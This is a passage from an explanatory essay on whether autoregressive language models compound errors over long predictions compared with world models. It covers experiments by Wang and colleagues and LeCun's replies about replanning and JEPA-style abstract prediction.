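The damage persisted in the recursive model but did not keep growing, measuring 13.3 points at three steps, 8.5 at six and 12.0 at ten. In the non-recursive models, it shrank at longer distances. Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with less error spreading through feedback, but do not claim to have identified the mechanism.

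Recursion cannot explain the whole difference, because the recursive model already lost more points than the others when predicting one step ahead, where it too makes only one prediction. The fully trained model had also received extra rewards during training, including rewards for accurate intermediate states. A fairer comparison is between the recursive model and the non-recursive model that had learned only from a teacher's examples. The difference between those two grew from about 2 points at one step to 9 at ten.

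Every model in this experiment was a language model that wrote one token at a time. The non-recursive method also wrote its list of changes autoregressively, with the earlier changes in context as it wrote the later ones, but it didn't repeatedly rewrite the state of the company and start again from the rewritten version. The results therefore support organising the prediction differently, and they show that developers can get much of the benefit without replacing autoregressive models.

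### LeCun's possible replies

LeCun's side has a good answer to the objection that world models fail for the same reason. A planner can avoid relying on a long forecast by planning a few steps ahead, taking the first action, observing the result and planning again. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes this kind of loop, in which an agent updates its beliefs about the world after every observation.

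Suppose the world model has an error rate of 1% per step and the system plans ten steps ahead. If each new observation reveals the true state, every ten-step forecast has about a 90% chance of being fully correct, whether it is the system's first or its thousandth. Earlier prediction errors do not carry over, because each observation replaces the predicted state with the true one. The consequences of earlier actions do remain, however. If a robot drops a glass and breaks it, seeing the broken glass does not repair it.

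Defenders of language models can use this reply too. A model that runs its program and reads the error message also replaces a prediction with an observation. The harness by Ma and colleagues does this when its auditor inspects the real files. If a system has to write a long proof or novel with no outside feedback, a world model gets no new observations either.

The other reply is that a world model should predict only what matters. LeCun's proposed architecture, JEPA, predicts an abstract representation of the future instead of every pixel of a video. In the debate reported by The Decoder, he compared this to how people plan an action without working out every muscle movement.

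For text, this would mean predicting the position on the chessboard, or the next idea in an argument, rather than the exact words. It addresses a weakness of log loss, because a system that predicted only meaning could ignore harmless differences in wording, such as the word-habit model's preference for "however".

It is hard to decide which details matter. A representation that omits a rook's location may be adequate for most of the commentary on a chess game, but fail when the rook moves. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that reproducing pixels perfectly should not be the goal, but argues that trying to reconstruct the original is a good way to find out what a representation has lost. It says experiments should determine how important reconstruction is.

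The experiments by Wang and colleagues offer some support for abstraction. At ten steps on ScienceWorld, recursive models that used a summary scored about 12 points higher than those that used the full history, though only 2 points higher on CEO-Bench. Differences in training may explain part of the gap. The summaries were ordinary text written by a language model, so the result supports condensing the state more than it supports JEPA in particular.

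Evidence for JEPA comes mainly from tasks other than generating text. Zidan and colleagues cite Meta's V-JEPA 2 as a world model useful for planning a robot's actions. Success there would support LeCun's view of the physical world, but it would not show whether such a system can write a long proof or software project more reliably than an autoregressive model with the same tools.
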